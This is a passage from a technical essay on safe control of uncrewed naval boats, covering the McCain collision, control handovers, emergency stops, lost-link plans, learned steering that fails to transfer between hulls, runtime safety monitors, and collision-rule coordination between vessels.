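The crew then ordered a reduction in speed, but the lee helmsman slowed only the port engine, because the two throttles were not linked. The port shaft dropped to 44 revolutions per minute while the starboard shaft stayed at 87, which pushed the ship further to the left. When sailors in the aft steering compartment took over, their station was already set to 33 degrees left rudder, according to the Naval Safety Command, and the rudder swung hard left. Control passed back and forth between the bridge and the aft station over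 26 seconds. The tanker struck the destroyer at about 05:24, less than three and a half minutes after the first mistaken transfer. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

According to the findings reproduced in PassageMaker, the steering and engines were in working order throughout. A large red button on the bridge would have returned the steering to the helm, but the crew thought it sent control to the aft station, and nobody pressed it. The U.S. Navy found that no one on the bridge was properly trained to use the console in a steering emergency.

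The mistaken transfer was possible because the ship was steering in a backup manual mode, which let the lee helm take the steering without the helm's agreement. The NTSB called the event an "unintentional, unilateral transfer of steering control". It also concluded that the touch-screen design made operator errors more likely, but identified the probable cause as weak oversight by the Navy, which led to poor training and procedures.

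A rested crew might have noticed the transfer in time, which complicates the lesson for designers. The lee helmsman said he had not slept the night before, and the 14 people in the wheelhouse had averaged 4.9 hours of sleep. People who hand control to autonomy software can also be tired, and a remote operator cannot feel the deck lean as an unexpected turn begins.

### How a vessel chooses between sources

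The simplest rule is fixed priority. For example, the platform control system might follow commands from a wheel aboard the boat before those from a handheld controller, then a remote console, and finally the autonomy software. A person aboard can then take over at once, without waiting for the software to release control. But the source with the highest priority can override the others by accident. If a technician leaves the handheld switched on in a locker with its throttle centred, it may keep sending zero-thrust commands several times a second. The boat then sits still while the remote operator orders 12 knots over a link that appears healthy.

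An explicit handover avoids this by giving control to one source at a time. The operator who wants control asks for it, and the current holder agrees. Before switching, the platform control system checks that the new station's rudder and throttle settings match those in use. It then records the new holder, notifies both stations, and waits for the new one to acknowledge. On the McCain, the lee helm needed no agreement from the helm, and the aft station took over with a rudder setting very different from the one in use.

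Acknowledgements are less reliable over radio than between two people on a bridge. If the last message is lost, each operator may believe that the other has control. Adding another acknowledgement doesn't help, because it can be lost too. A better solution is to keep the only authoritative record of who has control on the boat. Each handover gets a number one higher than the last, and every command carries the number of the handover that authorised it. The platform control system ignores commands with an old number and includes the current holder's name in every status report. This prevents two operators from steering at once, although an operator may still be slow to notice a change.

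If the current holder of control is a crashed computer, it cannot agree to a transfer, so the design needs a way to take control without agreement in an emergency. A crew that uses this override routinely loses the protection that requiring agreement provides, which is roughly what happened on the McCain. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight Led to Fatal Ship Collision* (2019) recommended that destroyers with this system use computer-assisted steering modes except in an emergency.

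Orders should also expire. With command expiry, the platform control system stops acting on an order after a short period unless a new one arrives, so the boat does not keep following the last order from a console that has failed. The period has to start when the operator sends the order. Otherwise, an order for full speed that sat in a network queue for 40 seconds would be treated as new when it arrived.

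Choosing the period involves a trade-off. Suppose a console sends four orders a second and the link loses one message in five at random. If orders expire after one second, four losses in a row will cause a false alarm:

average time between false alarms = 1 ÷ (4 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴) ≈ 195 seconds

That is one false alarm about every three minutes. With a two-second limit, it takes eight losses in a row to trigger a false alarm, and the average time between them rises to about 34 hours. However, a boat making 20 knots travels another 10 metres before it reacts to a real failure. Real links tend to lose messages in bursts, when a wave or another ship blocks the antenna, so the true rate of false alarms would be higher than calculated.

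An interlock blocks a dangerous command whoever sends it. Many cars with automatic gearboxes, for example, will not start in drive. On a boat, an interlock could keep the propeller disengaged while a mooring line is attached. The easier an interlock is to disable, the less it protects people. A switch that someone has to operate by hand on deck gives better protection than a setting that a remote console can change, because one mistaken message could turn off the interlock and the next could start the boat moving.

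### Emergency stop

An emergency stop has to work after other parts of the control system have failed. If the stop order travels through the same radio, network and computer as the throttle orders, one fault can disable both. An independent stop has its own receiver and acts directly on the engine, for example through a relay that cuts off the fuel.

In a common arrangement, a handset sends a steady signal that holds the relay closed. Pressing the button interrupts the signal, which opens the relay and stops the engine. The engine also stops if the handset's battery dies or the boat goes out of range. Once open, the relay should stay open until somebody resets it. Otherwise, the engine could restart when the signal returns, perhaps while a rescuer is in the water beside the propeller.

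A boat keeps moving after its engine stops. Where water resistance grows with the square of speed, a coasting boat's speed halves over each equal distance. If it slows from 20 knots to 10 in the first 40 metres, it needs another 40 metres to slow to 5. It may also lose its steering, especially if it steers by directing a jet of water. An emergency stop therefore works well when a boat starts moving unexpectedly at a dock, but much less well when it is already heading for a pier at speed.

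The supervisor of a trial may be watching a screen half a mile away, while the person most likely to get hurt is in the nearest boat. That person needs a stop control too. They also need practice using it, because crews can misunderstand what such a control does, as the McCain's crew did with their emergency button.

### A state table for four situations

The same command can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another, so designers can define a set of states and list the commands the boat should reject in each. The table below is a simplified example for an uncrewed boat. An emergency stop works in every state.

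| State | Who has control authority | What the boat accepts | What the boat refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moored | The dock crew | Equipment checks with the propeller disengaged | Thrust; a switch to autonomous mode |
| Towed | The captain of the towing boat | Lights and status requests | Engine start; thrust; a switch to autonomous mode; any remote order to remove these blocks |
| Remotely driven | One named operator | That operator's steering and speed orders | Orders from other consoles or from the autonomy software; expired orders |
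| Autonomous | The autonomy software, within the operator's limits | The software's headings and speeds; the operator's request to take over | Steering or throttle orders from a console that has not taken over; courses outside the limits |

Changes between states also need rules. A towed boat should never go directly to autonomous mode. Someone should first release the line and confirm the release with a switch on the boat. An operator then takes remote control, checks that the boat responds properly, and hands over to the autonomy software once there is enough open water.

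The platform control system should enforce the table, since the autonomy software is one of the sources it has to restrict. Enforcement may be hard on a converted vessel if the old controls have no "towed" state and accept any throttle order. The team would then have to put a separate device between the autonomy software and the engine.

The table also works only if the controller has recorded the boat's actual state. Few boats can sense a towline, so either someone must set the state by hand or the designers must fit a load sensor at the towing point. If the towline parts near rocks, a strict table will still block the engine from starting, even though starting it has become the safest option. The towing captain could carry a key or a short-range handset to override the block, so that the person who can see the rocks decides whether to start the engine.

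### The towing accident at Channel Islands Harbor

A US Coast Guard report describes three ways to control the US Navy's 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC): a handheld radio within line of sight, a laptop beyond line of sight, and autonomy software aboard. The handheld suits work around a dock, where its operator can watch the boat. With both antennas 2 metres above the water, the curve of the Earth limits the handheld's range to about 6 nautical miles, and a low-powered set may not reach that far. A single voyage can therefore involve at least two transfers of control, one when the boat leaves the handheld's range and another when the autonomy software takes over.

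On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the uncrewed boat accelerated past and capsized it. Rescuers recovered the support boat's captain, who declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that, according to a preliminary investigation, the uncrewed boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on" (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). The Navy did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction, and it declined to confirm that the craft was a GARC.

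Some later reports answered the question without evidence from the Navy. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) reported that a human participant had sent the command, and quoted the Navy as though it had said so. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* (2026) attributes the accident to software failures and human error, but the only report it lists is DefenseScoop's, which does not give that explanation. Its wording resembles that of an unnamed source in a Reuters report, who blamed the same combination for this accident and for a collision between two drone boats the following month. That source also mentioned communication breakdowns between the onboard systems and the external autonomy software.

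Manson's *Project Maven* (2026), a book about the Pentagon's use of AI, gives the most detailed explanation. Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled ...* (2026) quotes the passage at length. In Manson's account, the boat was a GARC running L3Harris software, with its engine in neutral and its autonomy mode off. A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomy mode. L3Harris told Manson that the operator did not work for it.

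If this account is right, the command most likely came from an operator's mistake. But the Navy has not publicly confirmed the account, the investigation is unpublished, and L3Harris has an interest in an explanation that blames another organization's employee. The account also does not explain what switched the autonomy on, since disabling a lock should only permit a change of mode. There may have been a second command, or the boat may have stored an earlier request and acted on it as soon as the lock was off.

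The accident illustrates how the state table's refusals would work, though this is not a finding about the boat's actual design. The boat would have been in the towed state. If the command was an engine start, as the Navy's statement suggests, the boat would have refused it. If the command removed the autonomy lock, as Manson reports, the boat would have refused that too, because the table does not allow anyone to do so remotely. Both refusals would apply regardless of whether the command came from a careless operator, faulty software or any other source, but only if somebody had put the boat in the towed state before it left the dock.

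The boat's reported behaviour after that shows why the state matters so much. According to Manson, its autonomy mode required it to stay 80 metres from all other objects. A boat on a short towline cannot get that far from the boat towing it, though the setting may be sensible in open water. The towed boat sped up, slowed down and swung in arcs across the front of the towboat, which is roughly what one would expect of a tethered boat following that rule. The rule does not explain why it then turned back and advanced on the capsized towboat, and Manson says the reasons remain unclear.

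The captain could not take control of the drone. Another towboat captain placed his vessel between it and the man in the water, and a third picked him up. People on the dock seem to have had authority over the drone, while the danger was to the boat towing it. Afterwards, the drones got a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode. The button corresponds to the table's local block on remote commands. The display would help a towing captain notice a wrong mode before leaving the dock, but Manson does not say whether towing captains also received a stop control.

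### When the link fails

A boat under remote control needs a plan for what to do if it loses contact with its operator. This is called its lost-link behaviour, and the operator normally has to choose it before the voyage. A single satellite outage can cut contact with a whole group of boats, so many of them may start their lost-link behaviour at once.

Stopping is the easiest choice to program and to predict. It works well on a sheltered test range, but in traffic it can cause the collision it is meant to prevent. If a ferry has turned to pass behind the patrol boat, and the patrol boat then loses its link and stops, the ferry will be heading straight for it. A stopped boat can also drift in the wind, and at one knot it will reach rocks a quarter of a nautical mile away in 15 minutes.

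Holding position prevents drift by running the engines against wind and current. This requires an accurate position estimate, and an attacker who jams the radio link may jam satellite navigation as well. If the estimate is wrong, the boat can motor steadily towards the shore while its software reports no movement. Even with an accurate estimate, a boat that loses its link and holds position in a narrow channel may block a ship that has no room to go around it. If somebody is in the water nearby, turning propellers are a greater danger than drift.

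Returning to the starting point gets the boat back to people who can repair it. But the straight line home may cross a headland that the boat went around on the way out. Retracing the outward route avoids the headland, but the tide may have fallen, leaving too little water over a sandbar. If the boat came from a ship, the ship may have moved. During a conflict, a returning boat could also lead an enemy to the ship.

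Continuing the mission makes sense for a boat mapping the seabed in open water, particularly if the link often drops for a few seconds. It is dangerous if the operator was about to intervene. For example, the operator might see a kayak that the boat's software has mistaken for foam, and the link might fail before the stop order goes out. A boat continuing at 8 knots would travel nearly 250 metres in the next minute.

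No single response is safe everywhere, so a better plan varies with time and place. For the first few seconds after the link drops, the patrol boat could keep its course and speed unless its collision-avoidance behaviour requires a turn. If the link stays down, it could then slow down and go to a waiting area with deep water and little traffic, chosen earlier by the operator. Inside a harbour, it might stop instead. A towed boat should do nothing. Each extra branch gives engineers more to test and makes the boat harder for nearby crews to predict, which is a reason to keep the plan short.

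The plan also depends on how much the boat can do by itself. A boat that was following an operator's rudder orders loses its lookout and its helmsman when the link fails. If its collision-avoidance software is poor, stopping may be the least bad option. A boat in autonomous mode loses only its supervisor, so it can usually wait longer before changing what it is doing.

When the link comes back, the boat should not respond to the operator's console immediately. The throttle may still be where the operator left it ten minutes earlier, when there was open water ahead. The operator should check the boat's position, match the controls to its current speed and rudder angle, and then take control through a new handover.

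## When learned behaviour does not suit the hull or the sea

The patrol boat can turn too late if its autonomy software learned to steer on another boat, usually a simulated one. The software orders a rudder angle that worked in training, but the new hull responds differently. This can happen even after a successful handover, when the software has sole control and both sides of the interface interpret every message the same way.

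### How a program learns to avoid a collision

Most learned steering uses reinforcement learning, which produces a policy through trial and reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the current situation. Designers have to supply a state (the numbers that describe the situation), a set of possible actions, a reward, and a vessel model that calculates how the boat moves after each action.

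Müller and colleagues used this method to teach the give-way rules for meetings of two vessels. The policy takes in eleven numbers, which cover the boat's own speed and turn rate, the other vessel's distance, bearing, speed and relative heading, and the distance and direction of the goal. It responds by changing the boat's speed or rate of turn. It gains points for progress towards the goal and loses them for rough use of the controls, coming too close to the other vessel or breaking a rule. To score rule-breaking, the team had to define "early and large enough" numerically. The boat must change course by at least a set angle within a set time, and must remove the risk of collision within twice that time.

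At first the policy's actions are close to random. Over millions of steps, the training program adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely.

During training, the policy controls only the vessel model. In the model that Müller and colleagues used, the boat always moves in the direction its bow points, and there is no rudder, current or sideways slip. A real hull skids outward in a turn and keeps turning after the helmsman centres the rudder. A policy can get high rewards for years of simulated sailing without having dealt with either effect.

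### The same rudder order on a slower hull

The simplest common description of how a ship answers its rudder is the first-order Nomoto model:

T r′ + r = K d

Here d is the rudder angle, r is the turn rate, and r′ is how fast the turn rate is changing. The gain K sets how fast the ship eventually turns for a given rudder angle. The response time T, in seconds, sets how long it takes to get there. If the rudder moves to a fixed angle and stays there, the heading changes after t seconds by

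heading change = K d × [t − T (1 − e^(−t/T))]

Suppose two hulls both settle at a turn rate of 1 degree per second for the same rudder angle, so K d = 1. After 30 seconds, the hull with T = 10 has turned about 20.5 degrees and the one with T = 20 about 14.5. At 12 knots, the first has moved about 26 m to the side of its original line and the second about 17 m.

Suppose the patrol boat's policy was trained on the quicker hull and now steers the slower one. The boat starts its turn to pass behind the cargo ship at a point that would leave the quicker hull room to spare, but the slower hull uses up some of that room. The officer on the cargo ship's bridge, who is waiting for a change large enough to notice, also sees a smaller turn.

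The slower hull also overshoots at the end of the turn. After the rudder returns to the centre, a hull turns through a further r × T degrees. For the quicker hull after 30 seconds, that is 9.5 degrees, so a policy aiming for a 30-degree turn learns to centre the rudder at 20.5 degrees. The slower hull reaches 20.5 degrees about 7 seconds later, then coasts through another 17. It ends up 37 degrees from its old heading, and the policy has to steer back. Adding the turn rate to the policy's inputs would not fix this, because the policy was trained on a hull that coasts through ten seconds' worth of turn at its current rate, and this hull coasts through twenty.

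A policy that orders headings instead of rudder angles, like the one Cui and colleagues trained, avoids most of the overshoot because an engineer can retune the platform control system for the hull. But the policy still determines when to turn, and it learned that timing on a boat that turned faster.

This mismatch can arise even if the software stays on one vessel, because K and T also vary with speed and load. The same boat may handle differently leaving harbour with full tanks than returning with empty ones.

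### A detector on a different mast

The software must detect a ship before it can avoid it. Developers train a detector on thousands of images in which people have drawn a box around each vessel and labelled its type. The program predicts the boxes and labels, compares them with the human ones, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the difference. The developers then measure its accuracy on images they held back from training. If most of the images were taken from a ship's bridge in fair weather, the accuracy figure mostly reflects those conditions.

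Collecting images at sea is slow, so some developers generate them. In *PyGemini*, Vasstein, Le and colleagues (2025) offer tools that build three-dimensional scenes and use generative AI to alter the images. They also warn that no standards exist for validating simulated data, so nobody can say how much scene quality affects the results. Real images are not a complete solution either. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) note that detectors of floating litter often generalise poorly from one natural water surface to another.

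A new vessel changes the camera's height. A system with one camera can estimate distance from how far below the horizontal an object's waterline appears:

distance = camera height ÷ tan(angle below the horizontal)

A skiff 200 m away appears 0.86 degrees below the horizontal from a camera 3 m above the water. Software calibrated for a camera height of 6 m would estimate its distance as 400 m. If the height is a setting, this is an ordinary interface fault that somebody can correct. If the detector learned from its training pictures how position in the image relates to distance, there is no setting to change, and the developers need new pictures.

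Movement has a similar effect. Even with the camera height correctly set at 6 m, software that fails to correct for one degree of pitch can place the same skiff at nearly 480 m. Engine vibration also blurs the image. The camera that Batista and colleagues used covers about 81 degrees with 2,448 pixels, so a boat 5 m wide at 1 km fills about nine pixels. If the mount shakes by a tenth of a degree during the exposure, the boat smears across three more. Spray leaves drops on the lens, and a low, fast boat throws up more spray than a ship does.

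Existing vessels also have masts, cranes and funnels that can block a camera's view. A mast half a metre wide, 3 m from the camera, hides a sector of about 9.5 degrees, which is more than 160 m wide at a distance of 1 km. A ship on a collision course stays on a constant bearing, so it can remain hidden behind the mast for the whole approach while the patrol boat holds its heading. A second camera elsewhere on the vessel can cover the hidden sector. Without one, the software needs to treat that sector as unknown, but a policy trained only with an all-round view will treat it as empty sea.

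### How often learned steering fails in simulation

Learned policies make mistakes even on the vessel model they were trained on, so judging a transfer starts with their record in simulation.

Müller and colleagues tested their policies in 10,000 random two-vessel scenarios. After ordinary training, the average policy complied with the give-way rules in 95.7 per cent of them. But only 21 per cent of the scenarios required the boat to give way, and in those compliance was 78.3 per cent. A trial report that quotes only the higher figure would overstate how reliably the boat gives way when required.

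The team then trained other policies on scenarios, found by an automated search, in which the current policy broke a rule. Compliance in real encounters rose to about 90 per cent. But these policies also got into more encounters, and they reached the goal in fewer than half the scenarios, compared with three-quarters for the ordinary policy. Across all 10,000 scenarios, the share with a violation fell only from 4.3 per cent to about 3.5. The benefit was much clearer on a harder set drawn from the search, where compliance in encounters was about 36 per cent for the ordinary policy and 72 to 73 per cent for the others. The study covers only give-way duties, not the stand-on vessel's harder decision of when to stop holding its course.

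In *JaxNaviSim*, Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues (2026) tested policies in much denser traffic. They trained the policies to imitate the recorded tracks of large cargo ships and tankers around Singapore, then ran them on 21,341 recorded passages through four groups of anchorages. The best imitation policy reached 78 to 93 per cent of its destinations, depending on the area, but its ship's hull overlapped another ship's in 20 to 45 per cent of passages. In the most crowded area, its median closest approach was 8.5 m, compared with 76 m for the human crews.

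Two methods of further training with rewards raised the share of ships that reached their destinations by about 2 to 8 percentage points, but changed collision rates by less than 1.5 points. Some of the collisions would probably not happen at sea, because the surrounding ships in the simulator repeated their recorded movements and never got out of the way. Even so, it would be unacceptable for a human crew to rely on every other ship to react.

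### From the simulator to the water

The 17-ton vessel tested by Cui and colleagues is the largest in these studies to use behaviour learned in simulation at sea. The conditions were easier than "congested waters" suggests. The coastline and fixed obstacles existed only on the software's map, though the moving traffic was real ships reporting by AIS. The boat held 10 knots, although it can reach 32, and an operator in the cabin could take over at any time. The paper shows the tracks but does not give the number of runs, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate.

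The comparisons between versions are more informative. The full policy had trained with randomly varied currents and received a history of recent observations as well as the latest ones. A version trained without the random variation swung back and forth along its route, much like the patrol boat correcting its overshoots. A version without the history steered erratically and collided. It takes a sequence of observations to show how a heavy boat responds to its controls.

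Batista and colleagues provide the best measurements, though their boat weighed only 36 kg. They changed the propellers, computers and sensors on a commercial research catamaran and trained a policy that commands two thrusters to drive it over floating targets 3 to 9 m away. They then ran 210 trials in simulation and 210 matching trials on the water, with 15 targets under each of 14 conditions.

Before the main trials, the team probed the output signals of the boat's control unit, a sealed product, and found that it limits how quickly a thruster command can change. A policy trained with this limit in its model hit all 15 targets on the water. A policy trained without it hit 11, used twice as much energy, and turned more than 120 degrees further than necessary on an average run. When the team also delayed the boat's position data by a tenth of a second, the policy trained without the limit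 hit only 9, while the delay did no harm to the other policy.

Changes to the hull mattered far less. The better policy reached every target with a 5.2 kg load mounted off-centre, and missed only one when the right thruster lost half its command. This suggests that engineers who convert a vessel should check most carefully what happens between the command and the propeller or rudder. A ship's old control system may have several undocumented limits of this kind. The trials used a small boat, with stationary targets and no obstacles. A change of load could matter much more on a large hull with more inertia.

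The sea can also differ from the model used in training. Pham and colleagues took policies trained in still water and tested them in a simulated current. With a Nomoto model of the ship, the arrival rate in one anchorage area fell from 93 to 76 per cent. Training with the current brought it back up to 88 per cent. Slow ships were affected most because they drift for longer on the way in. This is a problem for navies because a crewless boat has the least room when it is working slowly close to other vessels.

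### A trusted controller on standby

If engineers cannot prove that a learned policy will behave, they can use a simpler program, called a runtime monitor, to overrule it when necessary. In the classic version, the Simplex design, the learned policy steers most of the time. A trusted controller, simple enough to analyse fully, can take a basic action such as stopping the boat or turning it away. A software switch decides which of the two steers.

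The difficult part is the switching condition. A switch that waits for visible danger acts too late. It has to ask whether the trusted controller could still save the boat after the learned policy has steered for one more cycle. When the trusted controller stops the boat for a fixed obstacle, the condition is roughly:

switching distance = speed × delay + stopping distance + margin

At 12 knots (6.2 m/s), with a delay of 2.5 seconds, a stopping distance of 60 m and a margin of 25 m, the switch should act about 100 m from the obstacle. If the boat later carries more fuel and equipment and needs 90 m to stop, it travels 105 m after the switch and hits the obstacle, even though every program worked as designed.

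Turning limits matter just as much if the trusted controller turns the boat instead. Of the two hulls described earlier, the quicker takes about 39 seconds to move 50 m sideways and the slower about 45. A switch set for the quicker hull would therefore act about 36 m too late on the slower one. The error is larger if the obstacle is a ship heading towards the boat, because the gap between them closes faster.

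Some designs adjust the learned command instead of replacing it. The predictive safety filter in *Digital Twin of Autonomous Surface Vessels for Safe Maritime Navigation* (2024) simulates the vessel several steps ahead and searches for the smallest change to the command that keeps a safe distance. It also checks the vessel's final position in the forecast, to avoid a command that keeps it safe until then but leaves it trapped.

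The simulated results are good. *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023) reports 3 collisions in 300 runs with such a filter, far fewer than with the learned policy alone. In one area, though, the filter's margins held the vessel back even though a usable route existed. Pham and colleagues added a rule-based layer that forecasts each neighbour's movement and replaces the policy's plan if two hulls would overlap. Collisions fell from 20–45 per cent of passages to 1.1–3.4 per cent, and the arrival rate barely fell. In one area, the layer prevented 98 per cent of the collisions with anchored ships but only 76 per cent of those with moving ships, whose course it has to predict.

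In those main tests the simulated ship moved exactly as ordered, within loose limits, so the layer's forecast of its own ship was nearly as accurate as possible. On an existing vessel, a monitor is most likely to fail because its model of the vessel is outdated. Cui and colleagues used a geometric rule to remove unsafe headings, but the rule assumed straight-line motion, and the policy without a history still collided. One remedy is to update the model as the vessel sails. Menges and Rasheed describe research that retunes a vessel's hydrodynamic model in real time from its measured motion. The monitor then depends on an estimate that can be wrong, and it loses some of the simplicity that made it trustworthy. Another remedy is to repeat the stopping and turning trials after every refit, at several speeds and loads, and use the worst figures. This widens the margins, so the monitor will interrupt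 more often.

A monitor also fails when it shares sensors with the policy it checks. If the camera software misses an unlit skiff, the policy steers towards it and the monitor does not intervene. Poor data can be nearly as bad as missing data. The layer in *JaxNaviSim* loses its benefit once the positions of other ships contain random errors of 10 m or more that change from step to step. A separate radar for the monitor would help with both problems, but it would add equipment and raise the question of which source to trust when the two disagree.

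The trusted controller may also break the COLREGs. If it stops a stand-on vessel because the distance to another ship is shrinking, the other ship may already be turning to pass behind, which is the same danger as when a boat stops because its link fails. The smallest-change filter also conflicts with Rule 8, on action to avoid collision. Rule 8 calls for changes of course or speed that are made in good time and are large enough for others to notice, but the filter changes the command only when it must and as little as possible, so its changes tend to be late and small. Designers could give the trusted controller a different response for each type of encounter, but it would then need to recognise the encounters correctly, which is much of what they did not trust the learned policy to do.

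### Retraining and hand-written behaviours

Retraining the policy for the new hull removes the cause of the mismatch and can take little computing. Batista and colleagues trained theirs in about ten minutes on a gaming graphics card. Most of the work is in measuring the vessel and testing the new policy, since the old policy's record at sea no longer applies.

Developers can also train a policy for a range of vessels by randomly varying the vessel model during training. *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID* (2026) describes measuring the real boat and then varying its thrust, its hydrodynamics and the wind in training. *Learning to Swim* (2024) found in simulation that underwater vehicles steered better after a change in buoyancy and balance if their policies had trained with such variation. This training protects only against changes within the range it covers. The sea trials in *CORL-AUV*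 (2026) used policies trained for changes equivalent to about 0.45 kg of added weight, on an underwater vehicle that displaces 26 litres. Filling a patrol boat's fuel tanks changes its weight by a much larger proportion. A wider range makes training harder, which is one reason Batista and colleagues kept their hydrodynamic values fixed.

Hand-written behaviour also depends on the hull, but an engineer can change a line that sets T to 10 so that it sets T to 20, and work out what else will change. A learned policy has no line that sets T. Hand-written rules are difficult in other ways. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review, lists turning the COLREGs into algorithms as a continuing challenge. Hand-written rules can also leave out the hull altogether. In simulation, the learned policy of Cui and colleagues reached its goal in 93 and 90 per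 cent of runs on two maps, compared with 70 and 67 per cent for a purely geometric hand-written controller. They say the controller did worse because it does not account for the vessel's dynamics and delays. The number of runs was small, and a hand-written controller with a proper model of the hull might have done better.

For a single converted ship, hand-written manoeuvres with measured constants seem better, with learning confined to tasks such as recognising vessels, for which nobody can write adequate rules. A monitor is worth adding whether the manoeuvres are hand-written or learned. The argument for learned steering is stronger for a large fleet of nearly identical boats that must work in crowded water, because one careful set of measurements can serve them all. None of these experiments used a naval vessel, so a navy that chooses learned steering will have to find out how much its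 own hulls differ from the model.

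## How vessels fail to coordinate

Vessels coordinate by choosing compatible actions. If two boats are about to cross, one has to pass ahead and the other behind. Either order may be safe, but both boats have to follow the same one. If they don't, they can collide even when each has software that suits its hull and a clear rule about who controls it.

Vessels can coordinate in three ways. They can follow shared rules such as the COLREGs, which let each vessel work out what the others should do without any contact. They can send each other messages about what they plan to do next. They can also share a picture of where each vessel is and how it is moving, which each vessel's software uses to predict what the others will do.

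Mixed fleets make all three harder. The US Navy split its order for 30 medium vessels among three builders, and according to Ceder it wants to go from four uncrewed surface vessels to 30 in the Indo-Pacific by 2030. The first round of sea tests checked whether a vessel could interpret its surroundings, manoeuvre without an operator and stay at sea for long periods. A vessel could do well on all of these, and its software could still conflict with another builder's over which vessel should give way.

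### Two defensible readings of one rule

The COLREGs contain few numbers. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) quotes Rule 14, which covers power-driven vessels meeting on "reciprocal or nearly reciprocal courses so as to involve risk of collision". A programmer has to decide which courses count as "nearly" reciprocal and how close a pass has to be before there is a risk of collision.

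Published papers define encounters between vessels differently. *Staying on Spec* (2026) counts an approach within 10 degrees of the bow as head-on. *A COLREGs-Compliant Conflict Resolution Strategy for Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (2023) defines a crossing as two headings at right angles. Read literally, that definition excludes most crossings. Software that tries to infer another vessel's intentions has the same difficulty. *Active Learning-augmented Intention-aware Obstacle Avoidance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles in High-traffic Waters* (2024) notes that its conclusions can change with how the rules are interpreted.

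Suppose the patrol boat is heading north at 12 knots. Another uncrewed boat, with a different supplier's software, is coming south at the same speed. It is 2,000 m ahead on a track 300 m to the east, so each boat has the other about 8.5 degrees off its starboard bow. If neither turns, they will pass starboard side to starboard side, 300 m apart.

The patrol boat's software treats any pass closer than 500 m as a risk and anything within 10 degrees of the bow as head-on, so it turns 20 degrees to starboard, as Rule 14 requires. The other boat's designers chose 250 m, a reasonable distance for small craft. Their software finds no risk of collision and holds its course. The patrol boat's turn now takes it across the other boat's path. At equal speeds, the line of relative motion swings by half the angle of the turn, so, ignoring the time taken to turn:

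closest approach = 2,000 × sin 10° − 300 × cos 10° ≈ 52 m

If both boats had turned 20 degrees, they would have passed port to port, about 400 m apart. Either reading is safe if both boats use the same one.

Rule 14 partly covers this case, because it requires a vessel "in any doubt" to assume that the situation is head-on. An officer on the second boat might well have been in doubt, and therefore turned. A program that compares 300 m with a limit of 250 m gives a definite answer, unless its programmers defined a range of values to treat as doubtful. Even then, two boats running identical software can fall on opposite sides of that range's boundary if their sensor readings differ slightly.

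The second boat can still recover. The patrol boat is now crossing from its starboard side, so the second boat has to give way. It has a little under three minutes to do so, minus the time its tracking software needs to detect the turn. A 30-degree turn by the patrol boat would have been easier to detect and would have left about 230 m between the boats.

Crossings leave similar room for disagreement. The learned policy in *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) passed ahead of ships that approached from more than 45 degrees off the bow, leaving a good margin and avoiding a sharp turn. But Rule 15 requires the give-way vessel to avoid crossing ahead if circumstances allow, so another supplier's software might predict that the vessel will pass behind.

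### Three vessels with conflicting duties

The COLREGs assign duties between pairs of vessels. Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* that these rules put avoiding a collision above strict compliance but do not specify which duty to break when two conflict. An international safety code for autonomous ships, adopted in 2026, requires compliance with the COLREGs and so has the same gap.

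In the first example, the patrol boat is heading east at 12 knots and is about to turn to 130 degrees to pass behind the cargo ship. If a fast boat is also overtaking at 24 knots, 300 m behind the patrol boat and 200 m to starboard of its track, the patrol boat has to hold its course and speed for the fast boat but give way to the cargo ship. If it turns to 130 degrees at once, the fast boat will pass about 40 m away instead of 200 m.

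Slowing down would also break the duty to the fast boat, but it would keep the 200 m gap, so it is probably the better choice here. Slowing down is a worse choice if a third boat is close astern. Two suppliers could reasonably program different choices, and the fast boat's software has to predict which one the patrol boat will make.

Lercher and colleagues simulated a harder case in which three ships form a triangle and each has to give way to one neighbour and hold its course for the other. In the best solution they found, all three turn to starboard and break their duty to hold course. Of the 41 manoeuvres available to each ship, only two would have kept that duty, and both would have made the ship worse at giving way.

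The triangle also had 102 legally acceptable solutions, which are combinations of manoeuvres in which no ship could comply better by changing only its own. If two ships follow different combinations, they may collide even though both planned lawfully. Adding a preference for short routes to the ships' destinations reduced the number of combinations to 17. Regulators could reduce it further by ranking the duties. In a version of the triangle with a fishing vessel, ranking by vessel type cut the legal combinations from 92 to 50.

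In *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets*, Paine, Long and colleagues (2026) simulated boats repeatedly crossing a 64-metre circle at 1 to 2 metres per second, each meeting up to three others at once. When the boats used behaviours based on the COLREGs alone, 100,000 encounters produced 34 collisions (passes within 3 m) and 929 near misses (within 10 m). The test deliberately crowded the boats together, so these rates do not apply to open water, but they show that collisions can occur even when every boat uses the same interpretation of the rules.

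### Exchanging plans

Vessels that can communicate do not have to guess which combination the others will choose. Lercher and colleagues tested two ways of agreeing on one. In the more thorough method, each ship broadcasts a list of every combination that seems acceptable to it. A public scoring rule then picks the best combination that appears on every list. This took 159 messages in the triangle and 271 in one encounter between four ships.

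In the method that needs fewer messages, the ships pass around one joint plan. Each ship replaces its own part with its best response to the rest, until no ship changes its part. This took about 11 messages for the triangle and 17 for the four ships. The method reached an acceptable combination in every encounter tested, but often a worse one than the other method found, and in general it may never settle.

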